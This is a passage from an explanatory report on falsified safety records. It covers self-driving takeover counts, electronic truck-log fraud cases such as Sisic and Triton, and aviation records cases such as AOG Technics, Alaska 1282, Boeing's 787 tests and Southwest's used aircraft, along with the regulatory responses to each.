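Publicly ranking companies by takeovers is risky because a test driver's takeover is a safety measure. Vogt wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have managed. Templeton noted that companies typically told drivers to take over if they had any doubt. If a company's reputation depends on the number of takeovers, its managers have a reason to want drivers to wait a little longer, as in the last row of the invented example. None of these critics identified a company that had told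 its drivers to wait.

A narrow count like Apple's, which includes only important disengagements, reduces this pressure because a driver can take over at every construction zone without lowering the company's rank. The California DMV eventually accepted part of this argument, and cited the "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" as a reason for replacing the reports. But under a narrow count the company decides which takeovers were important, and the DMV had no independent record to check that decision against.

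## Falsified electronic truck logs and the response, 2018 to 2026

Unlike a company testing self-driving cars in California, which could improve its figures without making a false entry, a trucking company that wanted more driving time than the law allowed had to falsify its logs. Electronic logging devices, which record driving time from the engine, made this harder for a driver acting alone. But office staff and device providers can also access the records, and the main cases since 2018 involve them.

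### Ways to falsify an electronic log

| Method | Who takes part | What an inspector sees at the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without signing in | The driver | Driving time that belongs to nobody, while the driver appears to be resting |
| Misusing the right to edit | Office staff | Fewer hours than the driver worked, plus the original entries if the device meets the federal standard |
| Inventing a co-driver | Office staff and the driver | Two logs that both look legal |
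| Altering the log at the provider | The company that runs the device's software | A clean log with no sign of a change |

The first method is crude because the device stores the unclaimed time as unidentified driving. Transport Topics still called it a common type of tampering in its report on guidance by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), a group of enforcement officials and industry members that writes the criteria for taking drivers off the road.

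A carrier can get around this problem by inventing a co-driver and recording the extra hours under that name. Two drivers who share a truck may legally take turns, one driving while the other rests in the sleeper berth. According to Transport Topics, some carriers create the second account from a variation of the real driver's name.

The example driver from the earlier sections drove from 9 am to 9 pm, one hour over the limit. With a second account, the office could sign the driver out at 8 pm and sign in a co-driver for the last hour. The driver's own log would then show 11 hours of driving followed by rest. The driver could also continue until 6 am in the co-driver's name. At 6 am the first account would show ten hours in the sleeper berth, so another 11 hours of driving would look legal. Two accounts also allow 140 hours of work in eight days instead of 70.

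### The Sisic prosecution

Damir Sisic owned a trucking company in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, with about 11 trucks and between seven and ten drivers at a time. Each truck had a device that recorded its location and when it started and stopped. Sisic changed this data thousands of times to hide that drivers were driving more hours than allowed, according to the Department of Justice's *Trucking Company Owner Sentenced for Falsifying Driver Records*.

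In April 2018 one of the company's drivers died in a crash in Oklahoma. Sisic gave altered records to the state trooper investigating the death, and during a compliance review he gave an FMCSA investigator altered records for many other drivers. In October 2020 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to falsify records. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, starting with six months of home confinement, plus 50 hours of community service and a $1,000 fine.

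If "thousands" means at least 2,000 changes, the fine was at most 50 cents per change. Sisic also received a criminal record and lost some of his freedom, which probably worries other owners more than the fine. But the penalty depended on investigators discovering the changes, and he had been confident enough to hand the altered logs to two investigators.

FreightWaves' *Profits drive log fraud in trucking* notes that Sisic made his edits on an older type of recorder, a precursor of the ELD. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well the newer standard works. To get around the 2015 rule's limits on editing, a carrier needed either a device that did not meet the standard or a method that did not change the recorded driving time.

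### The Triton crash

Triton Logistics had a device that recorded driving time correctly. The carrier had 247 trucks, 167 drivers and a department that monitored drivers' hours. At 1:36 am on 16 December 2022, one of its trucks ran into the back of a bus on Interstate 64 near Williamsburg, Virginia. Three people on the bus died, nine suffered serious injuries and 11 had minor ones. The truck driver was also seriously hurt.

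The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024) reconstructs the crash from video and engine data. The truck was travelling at 65 to 70 miles per hour on cruise control, and the bus at 20 to 25. The truck crossed the road's edge line nine times in the three minutes before the crash. An alert driver could have recognised the danger about five seconds before impact, but the truck driver did not brake or steer away.

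The NTSB ruled out alcohol, the other drugs it tested for, phone calls and texting. It concluded that the driver was too tired to react. He had told investigators he felt "a hundred percent" when he set off that morning after about five hours' sleep. The investigators cite research showing that people are poor judges of their own fatigue.

The NTSB named the truck driver's fatigue as the probable cause of the crash, and Triton's fictitious driver accounts as a contributing factor. Other failures made the crash worse. The bus was moving unusually slowly, possibly because of a partly blocked fuel filter, and had no passenger seat belts. Triton had also chosen not to buy the automatic emergency braking available for the truck.

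### How investigators exposed the second driver

On the day of the crash, Triton gave the NTSB the truck's log data, which listed a driver and a co-driver. Both had the same Alabama licence number. Their login names were identical, except that the co-driver's ended in "tl".

Three days later Triton uploaded the data to FMCSA's system for reading electronic logs, and the data now listed a Virginia licence number for the co-driver. Triton said it had been correcting improper information, but the NTSB thought Triton might have been trying to hide the false account. Investigators noticed the change only because they had obtained the data twice, from different sources. The device's software did not have to record who changed a licence number or when, so investigators could not identify the person responsible.

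The driver had told state police that he had dropped off his co-driver at a truck stop shortly before the crash. When the NTSB telephoned the man he had named, the man said he did not know the driver and had never been in the truck. The man had worked for Triton as a local driver in Virginia until the company dismissed him eight days before the crash.

The driver then gave a different account. He said Triton had instructed drivers who ran out of hours to stop and call the hours department, which would sign them out and sign in someone else so they could keep driving. He also had a prepared story for inspectors and police, and told investigators, "I basically repeated what they told me to say," according to Trucking Dive.

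A single driver facing blame for three deaths is a weak witness against an employer. The investigators also searched the notes from earlier roadside inspections for Triton drivers who had recently "dropped off" a co-driver. They and FMCSA spoke to four of these drivers, all of whom had left the company, and all four described a similar procedure. An inspector who heard the truck-stop story once had little reason to doubt it, so the pattern became visible only when someone compared several inspections.

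Triton's hours manager said his team created all the logins, but denied creating extra ones for drivers. He suggested that the co-driver's login might have been "a mistake", and the chief executive could not explain it. Both denied knowing about fictitious logins, and in a lawsuit over the crash, Triton also denied falsifying logs. The NTSB did not accept the denials, because drivers could not create logins themselves.

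The device had recorded the truck's movements accurately, so the investigators could work out the driver's real hours by combining the two logs. He had been on duty for about 75 hours in under seven days, including nearly 18 hours in one day. He had broken the 14-hour limit four times and the 11-hour driving limit three times. In the three days before the crash, he had 7.5, 4 and 7 hours available for sleep, split into periods of one to five hours.

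### Why nobody caught Triton earlier

Triton's inspection record gave officials little reason to suspect its logs. Inspectors had put its drivers out of service in 2.5% of inspections, against a national average of 6%. Its trucks were also put out of service less often than average. False logs probably helped keep the drivers' rate low, because a driver who switches to a second account does not appear to have run out of hours.

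The one warning was an alert for unsafe driving at Triton, which FMCSA's safety scoring system had shown since December 2021. But the agency had never done a comprehensive review at the company's premises. It had audited Triton remotely in 2013, when the company had different owners, one driver and one truck. In 2018 it did a narrow review after Triton hired a driver who had failed a drug test at a previous job.

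Payroll records could also expose false logs at Triton. The company paid drivers by the mile, so a driver using two accounts would receive unusually large payments, and the supposed co-driver would receive nothing for those miles. The NTSB recommended that Triton compare its logs with records such as payroll. This would help a company catch dishonest drivers, but if the company itself had created the false accounts, an outside auditor would have to make the comparison.

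After the crash, FMCSA found false duty records and driving beyond 11 hours. It gave Triton a "conditional" safety rating, which allowed it to keep operating. The company paid a fine of $36,170 for these violations and for failing to arrange an alcohol test for the driver. That is about $146 for each of its trucks, or little more than an hour's revenue per truck, assuming two dollars a mile. This comparison leaves out the cost of lawsuits, but a carrier is unlikely to give up false logs to avoid a fine that small.

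Triton told the NTSB that it had since hired safety consultants and switched to another device provider. By February 2024 the company had undergone 211 further roadside inspections. None of the inspectors' notes mentioned a co-driver, and three inspections led to a citation for false logs.

### The call for an audit log

The NTSB asked FMCSA to require an audit log in every device. It would record when a driver signed in and who signed them in, who edited the driver's log, and any changes to licence numbers or the list of active drivers. The 2015 rule required an edit history for drivers' hours but not for their accounts, so Triton could replace the co-driver's licence number without leaving a record.

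An audit log would have identified the login used to change the number. The NTSB expects such logs to deter false entries, because staff would know that investigators could trace a change to them. A log would not prove that a second person was in the truck, and it would not identify who made a change if office staff shared a password. The device provider would keep the log, so the regulator would have to trust the provider not to alter it.

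FMCSA does not have to follow the recommendation, because the NTSB cannot make rules, as Land Line's *NTSB recommends more tech on trucks following 2022 crash* (2024) notes.

### Allegations against device providers

Triton's driver told investigators that his employer was not unusual and that people elsewhere adjusted logs electronically. According to later allegations, providers sold these adjustments as a service.

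Some of them concern Extra Mile International, a carrier with about 200 trucks. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reported that court documents and Overdrive articles had linked a device called Phoenix ELD to an alleged cheating scheme there. Drivers said in sworn declarations that the fleet's device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours when they asked.

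In May 2026 FMCSA revoked the registration of 12 devices. Two of them, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, shared an address and owners with Phoenix ELD. This is a reason to look closely at all three products, but it doesn't prove that they ran the same software or that the drivers' account is true. The declarations come from one side, and a revocation is not a finding that a carrier cheated.

If a provider alters logs, the method used in the Triton case may fail. Investigators there could add up the two accounts because the total driving time was correct, but a provider that can rewrite the stored data could remove hours or move them to another day. An inspector would then have to compare the log with a record that neither the carrier nor the provider controls, such as a fuel receipt. Toll receipts would also help, but drivers with ELDs do not have to keep them.

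### Revoked devices and shared software

Under self-certification, the maker of a revoked device could try to register nearly the same software under another name, and FMCSA might not discover the connection until someone complained about the new product.

*The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trade body, found signs that dozens of registered logging devices may run on the same software platforms. If so, a fault could remain in use in other brands after FMCSA had removed one that had it.

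Suppose ten brands use one platform whose software lets the provider delete driving time. If FMCSA investigates and revokes one brand, the carriers that used it must choose another device from the list, which still includes nine with the same flaw. A carrier could buy one of these by accident, and a carrier that wanted to keep cheating would only have to ask its old provider which brand to buy.

Software companies commonly sell one system under several brands, and this is not evidence of fraud. It can even help FMCSA, because a single correction to the shared platform would fix every brand. But FMCSA would first need to know which products share software, and a list of brand names does not show this.

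A revoked device can also return to the registered list under its own name. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Removes More Than a Dozen ELDs From Registered List*, FMCSA puts a device back once the provider has corrected all the faults the agency identified. This is fair to a provider that made an honest mistake, but it does less to stop one that deliberately changes logs, since the same people can run the corrected device.

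### New vetting and mass revocations

In early December 2025, FMCSA announced a new vetting process for electronic logging devices (ELDs). The aim, quoted in CCJ's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025), was to have bad products "blocked before they ever reach FMCSA's Registered ELD list". Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency had added safeguards but had not adopted the full third-party certification that Canada requires.

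Stricter vetting of new applications does nothing about devices already on the list, so FMCSA also stepped up revocations.

| Date | Devices revoked |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | 5 |
| 23 October 2025 | 1 |
| 20 November 2025 | 5 |
| 8 December 2025 | 3 |
| Early 2026, in several batches | 27 |
| 20 May 2026 | 12 |
| November 2026 | 133 or 121 |

The figure for early 2026 comes from FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). These actions total at least 174 revocations in 13 months.

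News outlets gave two totals for the electronic logging devices FMCSA removed from its list in November. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported 133, the number FMCSA announced. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) gave the same number and called it the most the agency had ever removed at once. Three days later, *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (FleetOwner, 2026) reported 121 and said the devices' providers had failed to meet federal registration requirements.

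The remaining 12 may have been duplicate entries, devices that FMCSA removed for another reason, or devices that it quickly restored, but none of these explanations is confirmed. Reinstatement does not seem to explain the whole difference, because FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) names only one device that had returned by 20 November. It is best to treat 133 as the announced total and 121 as an unexplained lower count. By either count, FMCSA removed more devices that month than Canada had on its whole list of certified devices, Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices*, which had 106 entries.

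Carriers had 60 days, until about mid-January 2027, to replace the revoked devices. After that, an inspector would treat a driver using one as having no log and order the driver out of service. The delay spares honest carriers from having to park their trucks immediately because of a provider's failure, but it also lets dishonest carriers keep using a device they may have chosen because it let them cheat.

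### The out-of-service rule of April 2026

CVSA changed its criteria so that inspectors could act against tampering at the roadside. Since 1 April 2026, inspectors have had to distinguish tampering from an ordinary false log (Dills, 2026, *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders*).

Federal rules already treated false logs and device tampering as separate offences. Section 395.8(e)(1) covers a false record of duty status, and section 395.8(e)(2) covers a device that someone has tampered with, reprogrammed or re-engineered so that it does not accurately record or keep the required data (NEFI, *CVSA To Enforce ELD Tampering As Out Of Service Violation April 1*, 2026). Tampering can now lead to a mandatory ten-hour out-of-service order, according to Lockridge's *CVSA Issues New Inspection Guidance on ELD Tampering, False Logs* (2026).

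The distinction makes sense because an inspector can still reconstruct the driver's day from some false logs. If a warehouse receipt shows that the driver was loading during time logged as sleep, the inspector can correct the entry, recalculate the hours and judge whether the driver may continue. If someone has changed the driving data itself, the inspector may have no reliable way to tell whether the driver is well rested or has been awake all night. The order deals with this uncertainty by requiring ten hours off duty, the length of a full legal rest, before the driver starts again.

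The inspector still has to recognise the tampering, which is designed to be hard to detect. Tampered records generally show no sign of editing, according to CVSA guidance reported by Transport Topics, even though federal standards require the device to show edits. An inspector might notice that the truck's location does not match the log, or that the log shows the truck covering an impossible distance between two entries.

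Inspectors could apply the rule during the International Roadcheck, CVSA's annual inspection drive, on 12 to 14 May 2026. They carried out 54,575 inspections across North America and put 3,184 drivers out of service, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*. Heavy Duty Trucking reported 146 out-of-service orders for tampering, 3.7% of all driver out-of-service violations.

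That is about one order for every 374 inspections, but it is a poor estimate of how common tampering is because it leaves out tampering that inspectors missed. CVSA had also announced in February the dates and the focus on tampering, so a carrier that had tampered with its logs could keep its trucks off the road for those three days. Ordinary false logs are still much more common in the official figures. Inspectors recorded 58,382 such violations in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*, though some of those probably involved tampering that the old system did not count separately.

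### Tampering and crash rates

CVSA used US inspection data from the May Roadcheck to divide carriers into those cited for tampering and those not cited. It then compared the two groups' crash records and inspection results over two years, and published the study in December 2026. Lockridge (2026) reports in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* that the cited carriers had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher.

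The cited carriers also did worse in inspections. The share of drivers put out of service was 7.31% at those carriers and 3.42% at the rest, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). The cited carriers' vehicles failed more often too.

CVSA warned that these are associations. The two groups probably differed in other ways, so the study does not show that tampering raised the crash rate by 55.7%. The vehicle results suggest one such difference. Changing a log does not wear out a truck's brakes, so a carrier with both false logs and defective trucks may be careless about safety in general.

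A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose careless carriers crash twice as often as careful ones, whether or not they tamper with logs. If 71% of the cited carriers and 10% of the others are careless, the cited carriers' average crash rate would be 1.71 times that of a careful carrier, and the others' would be 1.10 times. The cited carriers would therefore have a crash rate about 55% higher than the others, even though tampering had caused none of the crashes.

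How inspectors choose trucks could widen the gap. They use a score that rises with a carrier's safety problems, so a carrier with a bad record is more likely to be stopped and therefore caught tampering. Also, a carrier cited for tampering in May 2026 may not have been tampering when it had a crash a year earlier.

Some carriers in the comparison group must have tampered without being caught. If tampering does cause crashes, including these carriers would bias the result in the other direction, making the measured difference too small. Before its crash, Triton would have been in the comparison group, with a better inspection record than the average carrier.

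Tampering probably has some effect on crashes, since it allows drivers to work when they are exhausted, and the NTSB traced the Triton crash to driver exhaustion. The size of the effect across the industry is unknown. The November revocations may allow a better test. Researchers could compare the change in crashes at carriers that had to give up a revoked device with the change at similar carriers that kept theirs. They would still need to separate carriers that had used the device to cheat from those that had merely bought a bad product.

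Inspectors can use the association to choose which carriers to inspect without knowing whether tampering causes crashes, because a group with more crashes merits extra attention either way.

### Proposals for independent certification

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade group for US carriers, cited the crash figure before CVSA published the study. In November 2026, ATA released a plan with six recommendations (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity, combat fraud*). *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the plan's main aims as independent certification of devices, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers.

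ATA has a commercial interest as well as a safety one, because a carrier whose drivers work illegal hours can deliver sooner or charge less than one that obeys the limits. That interest does not make the proposal wrong. Carriers that follow the rules also bear the cost when FMCSA revokes a device they bought in good faith.

An independent laboratory could catch devices that fail to record driving time or that let users delete it. It could also compare the software of different brands to find out which share a platform. This would address the weakness NMFTA's researchers identified, if the regulator kept a record of the results.

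Certification would do less to prevent the other methods. Triton's device was on FMCSA's list and recorded the truck's movements correctly, so it might well have passed a laboratory test, even though the name attached to the hours was false. A test could catch that weakness only if the standard required something like the NTSB's audit log, or at least prevented a carrier from giving two drivers the same licence number.

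Providers can also change their software after a test, or alter the data on their own servers while the device in the truck works as certified. To detect this, FMCSA would have to keep checking devices in use. It could buy a subscription without identifying itself, drive a truck on a known route and ask the provider for extra hours. It could also collect logs at the roadside and compare them with the versions a carrier hands over months later. The NTSB caught the change of licence number at Triton this way.

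## Missing records and forged certificates in aviation, 2018 to 2026

Outside checks can expose false records in aviation as well as in trucking. In 2023 an airline ended a fraud in aircraft engine parts by asking a manufacturer about a certificate bearing its name. In three other aviation cases from these years, there was no issuer to ask. At one Boeing factory, someone opened a panel without making the required record, and at another, workers recorded a test they had not done. Southwest Airlines put used aircraft into service after officials approved them from summaries of their repair history.

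### How a certificate travels with a part

A mechanic who installs an aircraft part needs evidence of its origin and condition. In the United States this is usually FAA Form 8130-3. The European equivalent is Form 1 from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The industry calls both forms authorised release certificates. The company that made, repaired or overhauled the part enters its part number, quantity, serial number if it has one, and status, such as new or overhauled. An authorised person signs the form, which then goes with the part each time someone sells it. The maintenance release, by contrast, covers work on an aircraft.

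Buyers rely on a part's paperwork because they can check little of it by looking at the part. A mechanic can measure a bolt but can't see how its maker heat-treated the metal. Mechanics must also remove some engine parts after a fixed number of flights, and a part near that limit can look just like a newer one.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a part to a trader, who sells it to a repair shop. The shop fits it during an engine overhaul and issues a certificate for the whole engine. An airline's mechanic mounts the engine on an aircraft and signs the maintenance release. If the trader forged the part's certificate, the shop and the mechanic may have described their work truthfully, but the aircraft now has a part of unknown origin. An auditor at the airline might never see the forged certificate, because it is in the repair shop's files.

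### AOG Technics

Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran AOG Technics, a British parts trader, from a home office in Surrey. Between January 2019 and July 2023 the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine, which the French company Safran makes with GE.

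Zamora altered genuine release certificates on a home computer. He added false shipping memos that made it look as though AOG had bought the parts directly from Safran and other manufacturers. He also invented sales and quality managers, and sent customers emails and documents in their names. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reported that thousands of the parts were second-hand and had papers giving a false origin and status.

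The certificate, shipping memo and quality manager's signature would have looked consistent even to a careful customer, because the same person had made all three. Similarly, Highway Star's copies of a false log matched the pages in the truck.

The fraud came to light in 2023, when the Portuguese airline TAP asked Safran whether a part from AOG was authentic. Safran found that the certificate was fake and alerted the authorities. Regulators in the UK, the United States and the EU then issued safety alerts covering every part AOG had sold, and airlines in several parts of the world grounded aircraft.

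The Serious Fraud Office named American Airlines and Ethiopian Airlines among the companies that lost money, but did not say how many airlines or engines were affected in total. The number of parts is a poor guide to the number of engines because one engine can take many small parts from the same batch.

The Serious Fraud Office estimates that the fraud caused airlines and manufacturers £39.3 million in losses. The parts sold for £6.9 million, an average of about £115 each, so the losses were nearly six times what customers had paid. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* explains that the falsified records made the parts unairworthy. Even a physically sound part was unairworthy, because nobody could vouch for its history. The office said the scheme had put the public at risk, but did not attribute any engine failure to it.

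Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. He had made the forgeries himself, whereas in the SabreTech case prosecutors had struggled to prove what the people who signed for a shared job knew.

Buyers had little reason to contact the manufacturer about every £115 part, but even a few random queries can expose a forger who sells on this scale. Suppose buyers check one certificate in 1,000 with its supposed issuer, and the issuer always recognises a fake. A trader who uses 3,000 forged certificates has a chance of 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, of escaping every check. A trader who uses only 50 would escape about 95% of the time, so random queries are a weak defence against occasional forgery.

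### The door plug on Alaska Airlines 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a mid exit door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that four bolts meant to keep the plug from sliding upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free. Investigators said at a meeting covered by Michigan Public (2025) that even one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout.

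The bolts were in place when the fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Boeing then found five faulty rivets beside the plug, and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, had to replace them. Someone from Boeing had to take out the bolts and open the plug so that Spirit's workers could reach the rivets.

Boeing's procedure required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a finished installation in this way. The record would have cancelled the earlier inspection approvals for the plug, listed the steps for reinstalling it, and required an inspector to sign at the end. Nobody created one, so no inspector was assigned to check the bolts.

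| Date in 2023 | What happened | What Boeing's production records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Boeing reported the faulty rivets | An open repair job |
| 6 September | Someone painted over the rivets | Spirit's contractors recorded new rivets; Boeing's inspectors recorded paint |
| 18 September, morning | Someone opened the plug | No removal record |
| 19 September, early evening | Someone closed the plug without the bolts | No removal record and no inspection |
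| 20 September | An inspector signed off the related installation task | All listed steps complete |

The entry about new rivets was false, but Boeing's inspectors rejected it the same day. The contract mechanic said he had confused the aircraft with another one he was working on. His mistake did little harm because the rivets, unlike the plug, had an open repair job, which gave an inspector a reason to look at them.

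The inspector who signed on 20 September checked that workers had signed for every step of the rivet repair, and they had. She did not look at the aircraft for this check. By then, other workers had covered the plug with an interior wall panel.

The NTSB could not find out who opened or closed the plug. Only the factory's door team could do this work, but its most experienced member was on leave on both days, and no one from the team was on duty when the plug was closed. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so investigators could not use it. They worked out the timing from sources including badge records, interviews and text messages. One message included a photograph, taken for a discussion about refitting the cabin, that showed the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible places.

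A Boeing executive had told journalists that the crew that moves aircraft closed the plug. At the NTSB's hearing, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it. So it is known that someone left out the record and the bolts, but not who or why. The NTSB treated the missing bolts as human error and did not accuse anyone of hiding the work.

### Why nobody wrote the record

The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause. Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Door workers learned mainly on the job, and few had a chance to practise this task. The NTSB found removal records for opening or removing a plug on only six aircraft between 2022 and September 2023, at a factory that built at least 30 aircraft a month. This count excludes any removals that nobody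 documented.

Boeing had known about the problem for a decade. It revised its instruction on removing parts 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and the instruction came up in 16 FAA compliance cases from 2018 to 2023. Boeing reported nine of these cases itself. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections each time, but workers kept removing parts without the required record.

The NTSB also named the FAA's oversight as a contributing factor. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors listed 68 alleged violations at Renton but did not cite the removal instruction in any of them. The NTSB could not determine how, or whether, the FAA used past findings to plan each year's audits. The FAA typically kept its enforcement records for only five years, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see.

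After the accident, Boeing revised the instruction again and allowed only workers with extra training to start a removal record. This should improve the records, but it can't stop someone from opening a plug without creating one.

A planned change to the plug itself may do more. Boeing and Spirit designed two additional devices to hold the plug in place if the bolts are missing. Workers would have to engage these devices before they could fit the wall panel. Cords would also keep removed bolts hanging in view, so a worker could notice the problem without any paperwork. As of May 2025, the design still needed FAA approval, and Boeing expected to start fitting it to new aircraft in 2026.

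NTSB board member Michael Graham agreed with the findings but doubted that Boeing's systems could have prevented a similar accident even if someone had documented this removal and replaced the bolts.

Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026, Ryan reports in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. The fine covered hundreds of quality violations at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Kansas, as well as violations related to the door plug. The FAA said it was the largest fine the law allowed. In July 2026, the agency announced that Boeing could again issue the airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after months of reviewing production data that it said showed consistent quality (FAA, 2026).

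### Boeing 787 tests recorded as done

In spring 2024 a worker at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina noticed an irregularity in a required test where the wings join the body, and told a manager. Boeing investigated and informed the FAA. On 29 April the head of the 787 programme wrote to staff that several people had been "not performing a required test, but recording the work as having been completed", as Johnson (2024) reported in *Boeing faces new FAA probe after aircraft maker reports that workers falsified*.

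The FAA said only that Boeing "may not have completed" inspections of bonding and grounding, the electrical connections that carry currents such as lightning safely through the aircraft. It opened an investigation into whether Boeing had done the inspections and whether employees had falsified records, according to NPR's *FAA is investigating Boeing for apparent missed inspections on 787 Dreamliner* (2024). Boeing's own account establishes that workers recorded tests they had skipped, but when the FAA announced its investigation, it had not yet found that they had broken the law on aircraft records.

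Boeing said there was no immediate danger to flights. It began reinspecting every 787 still in production, and the FAA told it to write a plan for those already flying. These inspections can show whether an aircraft's connections are sound now, but a passing result does not prove that anyone did the original test.

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing whistleblower, separately testified to Congress that month that the company had taken shortcuts to build 787s faster. Boeing rejected this claim, and its disclosure about the skipped test neither supports nor refutes it.

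### Southwest's used aircraft

Southwest added 88 used Boeing 737s to its fleet, most of them from foreign airlines. An aircraft coming from abroad needs a US airworthiness certificate, which private specialists called designees may issue on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to review the aircraft's records and physically inspect it, which normally takes three to four weeks.

Designees approved 71 of the 88 aircraft the same day a repair station inspected them, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020). The designees told auditors they had relied on Southwest's summaries to meet the airline's schedule. Aviation Week's *Audit Faults FAA’s Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* adds that Southwest's process did not account for repairs with incomplete or inaccurate documents.

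In 2017, about three years after designees approved the first aircraft, FAA inspectors began finding improper repairs and foreign documents that nobody had translated into English. Southwest agreed to check all 88 aircraft, and each further check gave different results.

- In late 2018 Southwest carried out quick visual inspections of 32 aircraft overnight and found nothing wrong.
- By December 2018 its full review of the paperwork had identified 360 major repairs it had not known about, or about four per aircraft.
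- By October 2019 it had physically inspected 39 aircraft in depth. On 24 of them it found repairs that were undocumented, did not meet the standard or could not be verified.

Southwest had made more than 150,000 flights with those 24 aircraft. The inspector general estimated that these flights had put 17.2 million passengers at risk, but reported no accidents caused by the faulty repairs. The estimate counts everyone who flew on the aircraft, however small the danger from a particular repair.

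According to the FAA's reply, printed with the report, Southwest had reviewed 67 aircraft and evaluated 752 repairs by January 2020. It reported 125 problems in the main structure.

| Type of repair | Number |
|---|---|
| Undocumented, but equivalent to an approved repair | 19 |
| Undocumented and not equivalent | 18 |
| Documented, but not up to the standard | 88 |

About half of the undocumented repairs were therefore sound. Most of the problems were in repairs that did have records, so a designee who checked only that each repair had a document would have missed them. Southwest said it had replaced all the deficient repairs, and the FAA said it would ground any aircraft whose review had not begun by 31 January 2020.

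Until then, the FAA had let Southwest keep flying the unchecked aircraft because it accepted the airline's assessment that the risk was low. In October 2019 the agency's audit director asked for immediate action, possibly including suspension of the airworthiness certificates, but FAA officials asked Southwest for more risk assessments instead. Southwest responded to the inspector general's report by calling any suggestion that it would tolerate lower standards "absolutely unfounded", according to Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*.

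Department of Transportation (2022) examined claims by four whistleblowers, one of them an FAA safety inspector. It confirmed that the FAA had knowingly let Southwest operate the 88 aircraft before required inspections were complete. It neither confirmed nor disproved the claim that Southwest had pressed mechanics to sign for unfinished work, because the claim was very general and investigators could not get details of any specific incident to check.

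### What an audit of the records would have caught

Suppose an auditor had read the records each company held before anyone raised the alarm, without contacting outsiders or looking at an aircraft.

| Case | How the problem came to light | Would the records alone have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| AOG Technics | An airline asked the supposed issuer | Probably not; the forged papers supported each other |
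| Alaska 1282 | An accident | Yes, but only by comparing two of Boeing's systems |
| Boeing 787 tests | A worker told a manager | Probably not; the entries showed completed tests |
| Southwest's used aircraft | FAA inspections, then a full review of records and aircraft | In part; many repairs were in the full records |

Southwest is the clearest example of a problem that an ordinary audit could have caught. Its paperwork review found the 360 unknown repairs without anyone opening up an aircraft, so a designee who read the full records could have found them before the first passenger flight. But a repair with no record would have required a physical inspection.

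At Renton, an auditor who read only the rivet job would have seen a complete set of signatures. Boeing managers tracked delays in a separate system. An entry there on 17 September included a warning that if workers had to remove anything, "a removal needs to [be] written first". According to another entry the next morning, a mechanic was opening the door. An auditor who then looked for the removal record, three and a half months before the accident, would have found none.

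This comparison is weaker than checking a driver's log against a toll receipt, because Boeing controlled both systems. It would still have worked, because the managers who wrote the entries were trying to finish a job and had no reason to hide it. The same method would have failed at AOG, where Zamora made every document to match the others. Only outside parties, such as Safran, had records he could not change.

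The 787 case is the hardest to audit because no outside company holds a copy of the test result. If the test equipment stored its own readings, an auditor could compare them with the signatures. Otherwise someone has to watch the test, repeat it or hear about the false entry from a witness. At the South Carolina factory, several people had skipped the test before Boeing learned of it from a worker.

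## Misleading crash reports and California's new reporting rules, 2021 to 2026

A crash report should be easier to cross-check than a maintenance signature. Hardly anyone else could have known when Boeing workers skipped a test inside a factory, but a crash on a city street usually has witnesses outside the company, such as the other driver, police officers and ambulance crews. But a self-driving car's own cameras and sensors often hold the fullest account of a crash, and the company that runs the car sees it first. In the Cruise and Tesla cases, federal regulators had to ask what a company had left out of its crash reports, or why the reports came months after the crashes.

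### The federal reporting order

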